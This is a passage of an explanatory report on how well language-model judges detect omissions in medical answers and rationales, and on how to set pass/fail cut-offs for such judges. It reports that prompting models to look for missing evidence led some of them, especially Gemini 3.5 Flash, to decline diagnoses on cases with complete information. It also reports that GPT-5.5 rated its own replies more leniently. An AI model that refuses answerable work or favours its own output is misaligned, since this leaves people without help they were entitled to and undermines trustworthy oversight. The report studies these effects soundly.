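DeLucia and colleagues tested judges on two datasets. MedExpert has 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and clinicians recorded what each answer left out. The second dataset has 1,281 questions, each with one answer, from HealthBench, a large set of health conversations. DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if an omission could harm the patient, and they classified 34% of the MedExpert answers and 77% of the HealthBench answers this way.

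The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (a Llama model with extra biomedical training) and GPT-5 Mini (from August 2025). Each judge used three rubrics: a three-point scale for how serious the omissions are, a five-point scale for potential harm, and a checklist specific to the question. Excluding one circular case, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows the results for the five-point scale, with detection and false alarm rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

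| Judge | Dataset | Detection rate | False alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | HealthBench | 27% | 9% | 0.65 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | HealthBench | 11% | 7% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini | HealthBench | 68% | 37% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | MedExpert | 17% | 14% | 0.50 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | MedExpert | 5% | 3% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 Mini | MedExpert | 93% | 89% | 0.56 |

On MedExpert, GPT-5 Mini flagged 93% of the incomplete answers but also 89% of the complete ones, so it barely distinguished between them. On HealthBench, it ranked answers about as well as Llama did, and it caught more of the incomplete ones mainly because it flagged answers more readily.

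If clinicians used the judges to choose which answers to review, they would have to review 90% to 92% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Reviewing a random 90% would catch as many on average, so the judges saved no work.

Prompts with worked examples and an instruction to search for omissions made the judges flag more answers. On HealthBench with the three-point scale, Llama's detection rate rose from 4% to 47%. Its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. These mixed results only partly support DeLucia and colleagues' conclusion that the examples made the judges stricter without helping them tell complete answers from incomplete ones. Some of Llama's AUC gain may come from breaking ties, because a judge that gives nearly every answer the same score has an AUC close to 0.5.

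*Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review, describes a more encouraging result for a GPT-4o judge of medical answers. The judge's average error on a scale from 0 to 3 fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when the prompt included examples, and to 0.62 with scoring guidelines. But a judge can reduce its average error by becoming generally stricter or more lenient, so the drop doesn't show that this one got better at finding gaps.

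Judges in DeLucia and colleagues' study often reached the same verdict as the clinicians for a different reason. When a judge and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, the judge named the clinicians' main omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons overlapped partly in 45.2% and not at all in 30.2%. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge objected that it didn't say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as preeclampsia. A developer who added only what the judge found missing would leave the clinician's concern unaddressed. GPT-5 Mini sorted the cases into these three groups, so the percentages depend on its classifications.

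Judges failed to detect the omission in 49% to 77% of the cases where they passed an incomplete answer, depending on the rubric. With worked examples, this share fell from 77% to 50% on the three-point scale, but the judges then more often detected an omission and treated it as minor.

### The circular case

With the checklist on HealthBench, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues exclude this result because of how they made the labels. HealthBench supplies criteria that clinicians wrote for each question, but no scores for the answers. DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check each answer against the criteria, and counted the answer as complete if it met at least 75% of them. The judges then repeated this check using the same criteria, so their high scores show that they agreed with GPT-4.1, but not necessarily with clinicians.

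GPT-4.1 also produced the labels for the other HealthBench results. Those labels give every criterion equal weight, so an answer could count as incomplete for missing several minor items, while a judge using the five-point scale had to rate potential harm. This mismatch may explain some of the disagreement, but it can't explain the results on MedExpert, where clinicians recorded the omissions themselves and the best AUC was only 0.56.

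The excluded case still suggests that judges can apply a checklist that someone else has written. They seem to have more trouble deciding what belongs on one. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), a judge agreed with physicians 96% of the time on whether a model's diagnostic work met criteria that physicians had written. On MedExpert, where the judges had to write the checklist themselves, the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51.

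None of these judges was among the strongest available in 2026. GPT-5 Mini is a smaller version of a 2025 model, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so a current judge might be better at identifying what a patient needs to hear.

### Two studies with opposite errors

In two studies from July 2026, the physician Koyar Afrasyab tested whether models notice when the patient information doesn't support a conclusion. Afrasyab wrote both alone, so the studies are not independent, but their judges erred in opposite directions.

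In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash replied to the shortened conversations, and all four then judged all 200 replies. A reply passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed appropriate uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab labeled 50 of the replies without knowing which model wrote them or how the models had judged them.

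The other study is Afrasyab's *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026). The same four models each answered 300 clinical questions and cases, many with relevant details removed. They answered each one twice, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a prompt that told them to list the missing evidence and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if the evidence was insufficient. The main judge, a small model called GPT-5.4-nano, checked the answers for unsafe overconfidence. Three clinicians reviewed 120 of the answers.

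In the table, "unsafe" means the answer was too confident for the information available. The error rates for the shortened conversations use the stricter independent clinician as the reference. These error rates and the false alarm rate for GPT-5.4-nano are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| | Shortened conversations | Clinical questions and cases |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Four large models | GPT-5.4-nano |
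| Answers that clinicians labeled | 50 | 120 |
| Unsafe according to the judges | 16% to 34% | 44% |
| Unsafe according to clinicians | 48% (stricter), 30% (more lenient) | 6.7% (majority) |
| Detection rate | 29% to 63% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | 4% to 8% | About 40% |

The four judges missed many answers that the stricter clinician considered unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano missed none but raised about six false alarms for every correct one. Because its result was based on only eight unsafe answers, Afrasyab had the clinicians review another 72 answers, chosen to include more unsafe ones without looking at any judge's verdict. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six that the majority of clinicians called unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. With only six unsafe answers, its true detection rate could still be as low as 61%.

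The two studies' prompts set different standards. Suppose a model replies, "Halve the dose, although this depends on how much you take now." This passes in the first study because it expresses uncertainty, but it may fail in the second because it doesn't ask for the current dose. The second paper defines unsafe overconfidence in two ways. In its introduction, an answer is unsafe if it is definite and neither states its uncertainty nor asks for the missing information. The definition used for scoring joins these faults with "or", so a judge who takes it literally will flag far more answers.

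The clinicians' standards also varied. The two independent clinicians in the first study passed 52% and 70% of the same replies, with a kappa of only 0.47. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient, and Grok 4.3 was slightly stricter. Clinicians in the second study may have objected only to answers that seemed dangerous. They also saw different answers from those in the first study, including many from the prompt to look for missing evidence.

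The same judge can look lenient or strict depending on the **base rate**, the share of answers that are unsafe. Suppose a judge flags 80% of unsafe answers (its detection rate) and 20% of safe ones (its false alarm rate). If half of the answers are unsafe, it flags half of them, which matches the true share. If only 7% are unsafe, it flags about 24% and looks much too strict. If 80% are unsafe, it flags 68% and looks lenient. But the base rate can't fully explain the opposite results here, because the judges' detection and false alarm rates also differed.

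The choice of judge also changed how much the special prompt seemed to help. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the prompt reduced the share of answers rated unsafe from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of 24.6 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers, the drop was only 13.1 points. Among all the answers both judges scored, Sonnet passed 1,147 that GPT-5.4-nano flagged, while GPT-5.4-nano passed only 15 that Sonnet flagged.

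Three clinicians reviewed a sample of these disagreements. Afrasyab excluded one clinician's labels for this sample as unreliable, because that clinician had called 88% of the answers unsafe and given nearly identical explanations for most of them. The other two agreed with Sonnet on all 46 disagreements they could judge. This shows that GPT-5.4-nano was too strict, but not that Sonnet was good at finding unsafe answers. Among the 72 extra answers, Sonnet had scored only one that the clinicians called unsafe, so it may be as lenient as the judges in the first study.

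The prompt also lowered the share of correct diagnoses on cases with complete information, from 80.3% to 50.3%, because the models more often declined to give a diagnosis. The drop was 2 points for GPT-5.5 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures came from another language model, and no clinician checked them. They suggest, though, that a model told to look for missing evidence can report evidence missing when it isn't.

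Some of the shortened conversations in the first study were poor tests. The 50 labeled replies came from 33 prompts. By Afrasyab's own audit, 14 of the prompts were still answerable and 7 were administrative or rewriting tasks. Removing these prompts made the judges look worse: on the 28 replies to clinical prompts that really lacked necessary information, the judges passed 79% on average, while the majority of the three human raters passed 50%.

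Agreement among the judges wasn't a reliable safeguard either. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges passed. A model should also not be the only judge of its own answers. GPT-5.5 called 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three judges called an average of 30% of those replies overconfident. GPT-5.5's general leniency explains only about a third of that gap. The rest seems specific to its own replies, although the size of this effect is uncertain with only 50 conversations.

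### Checks of the rationale itself

The clinical measure closest to sufficiency comes from *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*. Medical experts read a question, its answer and a model's rationale. They count the steps needed to reach the correct answer, then count how many of those steps the rationale contains. An automated judge makes a similar comparison, using expert-written reasoning as its reference.

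This resembles Google DeepMind's coverage score, except that medical experts decide which steps are necessary. Like any average over steps, it can be high when a crucial step is missing. A rationale with four of the five necessary steps covers 80% of them, even if the missing one is the rule that connects creatinine clearance with the dose. A rationale could also lose points for reaching the answer by a valid route that the experts didn't have in mind.

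Li, Burre and colleagues (2026), in *EVIGEN*, describe a system from September 2026 that predicts outcomes, such as death within a year, from a patient's records. A language model then writes a rationale with five factors, each consisting of a quotation from the records and some reasoning about it, followed by a summary. A program checks that the quotations are real. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then reads only the rationale and answers twelve yes-or-no questions:

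- for each factor, whether the reasoning follows from the quotation, and whether it uses only facts stated there (ten questions)
- for the summary, whether it follows from the five factors, and whether it relies only on them (two questions).

A rationale passes only if all twelve answers are yes. Like the judge that couldn't see the image, GPT-4o can't use the hidden records to fill a gap. In one published example, a factor mentions a patient's declining exercise tolerance, but the quotation covers only changes in weight. A judge with the full records might find the missing fact there and pass the factor. (In this example, a separate verifier flagged the problem.)

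A rationale can get a yes on all twelve questions and still be insufficient for its prediction. The same patient's rationale lists heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and an irregular heartbeat, and gives an 88% probability of death within a year. A reader could conclude from these facts that the risk is high, but not that it is 88% rather than 60%. None of the questions covers the step from the facts to the percentage, and the prompt tells GPT-4o not to judge whether the prognosis is right.

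Li and colleagues don't compare GPT-4o's verdicts with clinicians' verdicts. In their human study, seven medical students rated the rationales for 20 patients on usability, trust and similar qualities. Six of the seven preferred EviGen's rationales to ordinary model explanations and to the raw evidence. EviGen's rationales averaged 3.29 out of 5 for sufficient detail, and the ordinary explanations averaged 2.00. But the students had no access to the patients' records and had to assume that the predictions and quotations were correct, so their ratings show what they found useful but not whether GPT-4o can detect gaps.

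EviGen's separate verifier, a small Llama model, was trained on rationales that GPT-4o-mini had deliberately corrupted. It scored the original rationale above a corrupted version 98.8% of the time, but it was less effective on rationales that had not been deliberately corrupted. Li and colleagues generated ten of these for each of 300 patients, ranked them by the verifier's score and had GPT-4o check them. The lowest-ranked rationales passed only modestly less often than the others (42% versus 54%), and GPT-4o's checks were not validated. The training data also included rationales with steps deleted, to teach the verifier to notice missing content, but its overall score does not take missing content into account.

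### Verifiers that look things up

A judge that relies on memory may accept a false medical claim, so some verifiers search medical sources before deciding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one called Med-TIV in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. It reads a question and a chain of thought, searches PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks, repeating the search if necessary, and then decides whether the reasoning contains any errors.

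Zhang and colleagues tested whether Med-TIV helped another model answer exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, answered 61% of MedQA exam questions correctly in a single attempt. A majority vote over up to 32 attempts raised this to 66%, and counting only the attempts that Med-TIV accepted raised it to 75%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the training rather than the searches, since in a separate comparison a version without search reached 69.6% and adding search raised this by only about one point.

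The evaluation included no comparison with clinicians' views of the reasoning, and exam accuracy doesn't measure whether Med-TIV detects gaps. Searching might make it worse at detecting them. If the dosing advice omits the label's rule, a verifier can fill the gap itself by looking the rule up, then confirm that half the dose is correct and find no error. As with added premises, the verifier should list each fact it looked up as a possible gap.

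Physicians and a judge also rated clinical reasoning more broadly in *Beyond the Individual* (2026), scoring 150 model-written clinical notes on several rubrics. On IDEA, a rubric for the reasoning in a note, their scores had a correlation of 0.86. A judge could reach a correlation this high without noticing individual gaps.

### How often clinicians agree with each other

How much clinicians agree with one another depends on what they rate, and it limits how well any judge can match them. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (2026) compares a judge with a senior ophthalmologist and a resident on 640 answers to questions about eyes, using kappa to measure agreement.

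| Property | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The judge agreed with each doctor on accuracy and empathy more than the doctors agreed with each other, but on completeness it agreed with them less than they did with each other. Disagreement between doctors therefore explains only part of the judge's difficulty with omissions.

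Other results from 2026 show a similar contrast between tasks. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a kappa of 0.85 between a judge and physicians on 1,285 exchanges with surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic, but the physicians were judging whether responses were correct. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, such as extracting information from records, and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex ones, such as diagnosis and safety. On the complex tasks, physicians agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.57 to 0.73.

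Clinicians can agree closely on the quality of a rationale. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, three senior orthopedic specialists rated the models' rationales about low back pain. The intraclass correlation for understanding and reasoning was 0.85 for DeepSeek's rationales and 0.79 for ChatGPT's, where 1 means the raters gave identical scores and around 0 means their scores were unrelated.

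In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, by contrast, agreement was just 0.02 when clinicians rated the completeness of emergency advice. The clinicians may have disagreed about what such advice must include. But this measure is also low when the answers are similar in quality, because raters then have few differences to agree on.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer gets the same rating. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters scored 110 answers for clinical risk and for how well they followed guidelines. The raters gave identical scores 98.2% of the time, yet kappa was 0.49, with a plausible range from about zero to 1.

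*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. It cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of them, and combining the judges helped only a little. So the Mayo Clinic judge's kappa of 0.85 on correctness is no evidence that it would detect a missing step in a rationale.

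## Choosing the cut-off between sufficient and insufficient

A judge scores each rationale on a scale, but the developer of the warranty chatbot must either show a reply to the customer or hold it back. The developer therefore needs a cut-off score that separates a pass from a fail.

A developer using Google DeepMind's coverage scale could accept only 4s, since a 3 means that a necessary step is missing. But this cut-off relies on judges applying the definitions exactly, and in *C²-Faith* judges gave high scores to solutions missing most of their middle steps.

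Judges also use the same scale differently. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares scores from 1 to 10 for solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the range, while two Qwen3 models gave mostly scores near 10, so a cut-off that is strict for the GPT-OSS models would reject few of the solutions scored by the Qwen3 models. The language of evaluation also affects scores. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), judges using one of the scoring ranges gave the maximum about a third of the time when evaluating in English but only 14.3% of the time in Chinese.

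### What each mistake costs

The best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let r be the cost of rejecting a sufficient rationale and m the cost of accepting an insufficient one. If a rationale has probability p of being insufficient, accepting it costs pm on average and rejecting it costs (1 − p)r. Accepting is cheaper when

pm < (1 − p)r, which rearranges to p < r / (r + m)

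If wrongly accepting a rationale is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the best rule is to accept it when the probability that it is insufficient is below 50%. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, this limit falls to 1/11, or about 9.1%. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) gives the same rule for classifiers in general, where the limit is 1/4 when one error is three times as bad as the other.

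The harms of accepting an insufficient rationale and of rejecting a sufficient one affect the choice of cut-off only through their ratio. Someone filtering a large pool of training data loses little by discarding a good example, but a patient who follows unsupported dosing advice could be seriously harmed.

A score of 3 out of 4 doesn't mean a 75% chance of being sufficient. To apply the rule, a developer needs to know how often rationales with each score are insufficient. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 rationales, and experts call 100 of them insufficient:

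| Judge's score | Insufficient | Sufficient | Chance of being insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 765 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 35 | 108 | 24.5% |
| 2 or less | 40 | 27 | 59.7% |

If a wrong acceptance costs ten times as much, the developer should reject the 3s, because 24.5% is above the limit of 9.1%. At equal costs the limit is 50%, so the 3s should pass. Adding up the costs gives the same result:

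| Scores rejected | Insufficient, caught | Insufficient, accepted | Sufficient, rejected | Total cost at 10 to 1 | Total cost at 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 or less | 40 | 60 | 27 | 627 | 87 |
| 3 or less | 75 | 25 | 135 | 385 | 160 |
| All | 100 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The stricter cut-off catches 35 more insufficient rationales but wrongly rejects 108 more sufficient ones, so it is better when a wrong acceptance is more than about 3.1 times as bad as a wrong rejection (108/35). If the two errors are equally bad, the judge is hardly worth using, since it makes at least 87 errors, only slightly fewer than the 100 made by accepting every rationale.

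Readers of the accepted rationales may care most about what share of them are insufficient. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) calls this share the **false omission rate**. Here it is 60 of 933 (6.4%) with the lenient cut-off and 25 of 790 (3.2%) with the strict one. The 6.4% is below the limit of 9.1%, but this doesn't justify keeping the lenient cut-off, because the 6.4% averages the 3s with the much safer 4s and the cost rule applies to each score separately.

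### The same judge on a different batch

These figures also depend on the base rate, which here is the share of rationales that are insufficient. In the next table, the judge's detection and false alarm rates stay fixed and only the batch changes.

| Insufficient in the batch | Insufficient among accepted, lenient cut-off | Insufficient among accepted, strict cut-off | Chance that a 3 is insufficient |
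|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 24.5% |
| 30% | 21.0% | 11.2% | 55.6% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 22.7% | 74.5% |

If 2% of rationales are insufficient, those scored 3 should pass even when a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, because their 5.6% chance of being insufficient is below the 9.1% at which rejecting becomes the better choice. If 30% are insufficient, rationales scored 3 should fail even when the two errors are equally bad. A developer who picks a cut-off on a test set that is half insufficient will therefore reject far too many rationales when insufficient ones are rare.

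### What a cut-off can't repair

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. If a judge scores at random, any cut-off that rejects 75% of the insufficient rationales also rejects 75% of the sufficient ones, or 675 of the 900. If accepting an insufficient rationale is 10 times as bad as rejecting a sufficient one, it is best to ignore such a judge and reject everything.

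The invented judge's AUC of about 0.82 is generous. DeLucia and colleagues' judges of medical answers had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.66. Adding worked examples to the prompt made those judges flag more answers but didn't reliably improve how well they ranked them.

To compare seven judges fairly, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of harmless edits to scientific claims, such as reordering clauses, left its verdict unchanged. They also made edits that took a claim further than its evidence, such as deleting "may". This second kind of edit is close to a test of sufficiency, because the same evidence has to support a stronger claim.

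The cut-offs that achieved this ranged from 0.25 to 3.25. With them, Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted to 56% of the overreaching edits and Llama 4 Scout to only 9%, a difference that a badly placed cut-off can't explain. The average was 32%, and judges missed deleted hedges most often.

**Bunched scores** cause a related problem. If a judge gives 90% of rationales the top score, a developer can only accept all of them or none. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges often scored the better of two responses above 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly lower, with frequent ties. The scores also changed from run to run, which matters more when they are close together.

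One way to separate tied rationales is to use the probabilities behind the score. If a judge gives a 60% probability to writing "4" and 40% to writing "3", its expected score is 3.6, compared with 4.0 if it gives "4" a probability of 100%. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for combining judges reached an average rank correlation of 0.26 using whole-number scores alone and 0.37 using expected scores as well. Expected scores create more possible cut-offs, but they help only if the judge is less certain about rationales with gaps. A judge that fails to detect the missing repair date may still give "4" a probability of 100%.

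### Setting the cut-off on labeled rationales

A developer who has decided on the costs can set the cut-off as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the rationales the judge will actually check, from the same subject and the same writer.
2. Have experts label each one sufficient or insufficient, using a written standard for what the reader may add and without seeing the judge's scores.
3. Calculate the share of insufficient rationales at each score, and reject the scores where it exceeds r/(r + m).
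4. Measure the detection and false alarm rates on a second labeled sample, since the cut-off that looks best on the first may owe part of its success to luck.

The sample has to be larger than it may seem, because the detection rate depends only on the insufficient rationales in it. A judge with a true miss rate of q catches all n of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So if the judge catches all n, its miss rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If 10% of rationales are insufficient, a sample of 300 contains about 30 of them, and a judge that catches all 30 could still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 insufficient rationales, which means labeling about 3,000 in total.

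The bound rises quickly once there are misses. With 3 misses among 30, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 24%.

Sending a middle band of doubtful cases to a person can reduce the total loss. Suppose the person is always right, and a check counts as a loss of 0.5, a wrong rejection as 1 and a wrong acceptance as 10. If p is the probability that a rationale is insufficient, accepting it has a lower expected loss than checking it when 10p < 0.5, so when p is below 5%. Rejecting it has a lower expected loss than checking it when 1 − p < 0.5, so when p is above 50%. In the invented batch, rationales scored 4 pass, those scored 3 go to a person and the rest fail. The total loss is 348.5, compared with 385 for the best single cut-off, and someone has to read 143 rationales.

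A second model may be a poor substitute for a human reviewer. Rao (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two cheap judges with three language models on tasks that people had also judged. On the items where the cheap judges were most confidently wrong, more than 85% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with about half if the errors had been independent. Confident errors also fall outside the middle band, so people should check a small random sample of the accepted rationales.

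**After any change to the judge or prompt**, the developer has to set the cut-off again. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two alternative prompts changed the GPT-OSS judges' scores but barely changed how they ranked solutions, with rank correlations above 0.9. An old cut-off could therefore become much stricter or more lenient even though the judge is no better or worse. If the rationales still come from the same source, the developer can rescore the same sample and keep the experts' labels. But if the developer used that sample to choose between several prompts, a fair test requires newly labeled rationales. New labels are also needed when the subject changes or a different model writes the rationales, because the gaps and the base rate may change.

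### Borrowing a method from exams

Exam boards also have to choose pass marks, and many use the **Angoff method**, which William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass. Each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The estimates are averaged for each question, and the pass mark is the sum of these averages.

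For rationales, the experts would imagine one that is only just sufficient and estimate how likely it is to contain each item on a checklist. For the dosing advice, they might give these estimates:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Kidney test result | 1.0 |
| Current dose | 1.0 |
| Label's dosing rule | 1.0 |
| How the drug leaves the body | 0.5 |
| Where the label's rule comes from | 0.2 |
| Pass mark | 3.7 |

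A rationale would then need four of the five items to pass. But one that contained everything except the dosing rule would pass despite being insufficient. The method suits exams because a good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another. The other items in a rationale can't make up for a missing premise, so any item with an estimate close to 1 should be compulsory.

The pass mark also depends on the judge scoring accurately. If a judge tends to credit rationales with items they don't contain, the developer still needs labeled rationales to correct for it. The method seems most useful before labeling starts, because very different estimates for an item reveal that the experts disagree about what the reader may add.

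### Cut-offs with a guarantee

Statisticians have developed ways to choose a cut-off that keeps an error rate below a target, whatever the judge's quality. The best known is conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. To limit the share of insufficient rationales that the judge accepts to a target α, a developer takes n labeled insufficient rationales and chooses the most lenient cut-off for which

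(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next rationale as a miss. With 100 insufficient rationales and a target of 10%, the judge may miss at most 9. The invented judge misses 25 even with its strict cut-off, so the developer would have to reject every rationale. With a target of 30%, the strict cut-off passes, because 26/101 is 25.7%. The guarantee therefore limits how often a weak judge misses insufficient rationales, but it can make the judge useless.

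The guarantee also requires that new rationales come from the same source as the labeled ones and that a stricter cut-off never increase the error being limited. The miss rate meets the second condition, but the false omission rate may not, because a stricter cut-off can reject sufficient rationales faster than insufficient ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the approach to errors that don't meet the second condition.

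The guarantee from conformal risk control also holds only on average over many possible samples. With no misses among 30 insufficient rationales, the method gives a bound of 1/31, or 3.2%, while the earlier 95% bound was nearly 10%. A hospital that sets one cut-off from one sample has more reason to care about the 95% bound, since it can't average out an unlucky sample.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use a bound of this second kind in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. Their judges assess whether answers to factual questions are correct, and give a verdict only when confident enough. An uncertain judge searches the web and tries again, and if still uncertain, passes the answer to a person. Average error rates stayed at or below the target in every test, but with a target of 5%, the judges gave almost no verdicts on the two harder sets of questions. With a target of 20%, the best judge gave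 verdicts on 86% of one model's answers in one of those sets.

The judges were small models from 2024 and 2025, and another language model supplied the "correct" labels by comparing answers with references. The bound therefore limits disagreement with that model, and careless expert labels would weaken a bound in the same way. Searching the web during a test of sufficiency would also risk filling gaps in the rationale, as with Med-TIV. Badshah and colleagues point out that trying many cut-offs requires a stricter bound, since one of them may meet the target by luck.

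Before trying any of these methods, a developer can calculate whether the target is realistic. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a share μ of outputs is bad and the target among accepted outputs is α, even a perfect judge has to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. With 10% insufficient and a target of 5%, that is 5.3%, or 53 of the 1,000. The invented judge's strict cut-off meets the target but withholds 210, because it also rejects good rationales. Kotte also tested what happens when a cut-off moves to another dataset whose base error rate is above the target. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. The tasks included extracting names and answering factual questions, not judging rationales, but a cut-off for competition mathematics could easily fail in the same way on dosing advice.

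*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses "sufficiency certificates" to decide when a model can stop writing. For each word or word fragment, the system compares the probability the full model gives it with the probability from a weakened version, such as one without the retrieved documents. If the full model gives 80% and the weakened one 20%, the step adds ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, to the evidence. The system stops the model when a statistic based on this evidence crosses a threshold. This rule is meant to keep the rate of premature stops below a target.

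A stop counts as premature if the answer would still have changed or the text breaks off mid-sentence. "The repair is not covered" would therefore count as sufficient without any reasoning, as soon as the model had settled on that answer. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Across six datasets, 13.2% to 22.7% of all outputs had strong evidence by this measure but a wrong answer.

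Even the promised limit on premature stops depends on tuning. With a target of 10%, the rate of premature stops was between 11.2% and 14.7% on all six datasets. It fell below 10% on each after Shihab and colleagues inflated two of the system's estimates. A developer who needs to know whether a rationale supports its answer still has to use expert labels.

### How much agreement to demand

Some models judge too poorly to be worth choosing a cut-off for. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part test to exclude them. In the study, 54 models and three human annotators scored 1,994 answers against reference answers. To pass, a model's scores must first correlate at 0.80 or higher with the average human score. Its kappa with the humans must then be no more than one standard deviation below the humans' kappa with each other, which averaged 0.80.

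Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the first part and 27 passed both, with kappas of about 0.75 to 0.81. The second part is needed because correlation ignores constant differences. In one of Han and colleagues' illustrations, a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with the humans but a kappa of 0.45.

That judge may work well for someone who sets their own cut-off, because it ranks answers almost as people do and a lower cut-off could correct most of its harshness. It would make more sense to set the cut-off first and then calculate kappa from the judge's pass or fail verdicts.

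Stab and Gurevych's annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 on sufficiency, so matching that level would be a meaningful result for a judge. Afrasyab's two independent clinicians reached only 0.47, and a judge could match that while missing many gaps. When experts agree so little, they should decide what the reader may add to the rationale before anyone tests a judge against them.

High overall agreement can also hide a weakness with omissions. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven judges chose the better of two answers, where the worse one contained a known type of flaw. On a set of difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 89.7%. But when the flaw was an omitted qualification, it chose correctly only 59.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate overall (80.5%) but better on omissions (70.5%).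 The set included only pairs that at least one of the judges had got wrong, so these rates don't apply to ordinary answers.

Han and colleagues' test would not reveal this, because it measures whether answers match a reference. A judge of sufficiency should also have to detect a minimum share of rationales with real gaps, at the cut-off the developer plans to use. In the invented example, the judge detects 75% of them with the strict cut-off and 40% with the lenient one, so a developer who requires 70% could use it only with the strict cut-off.
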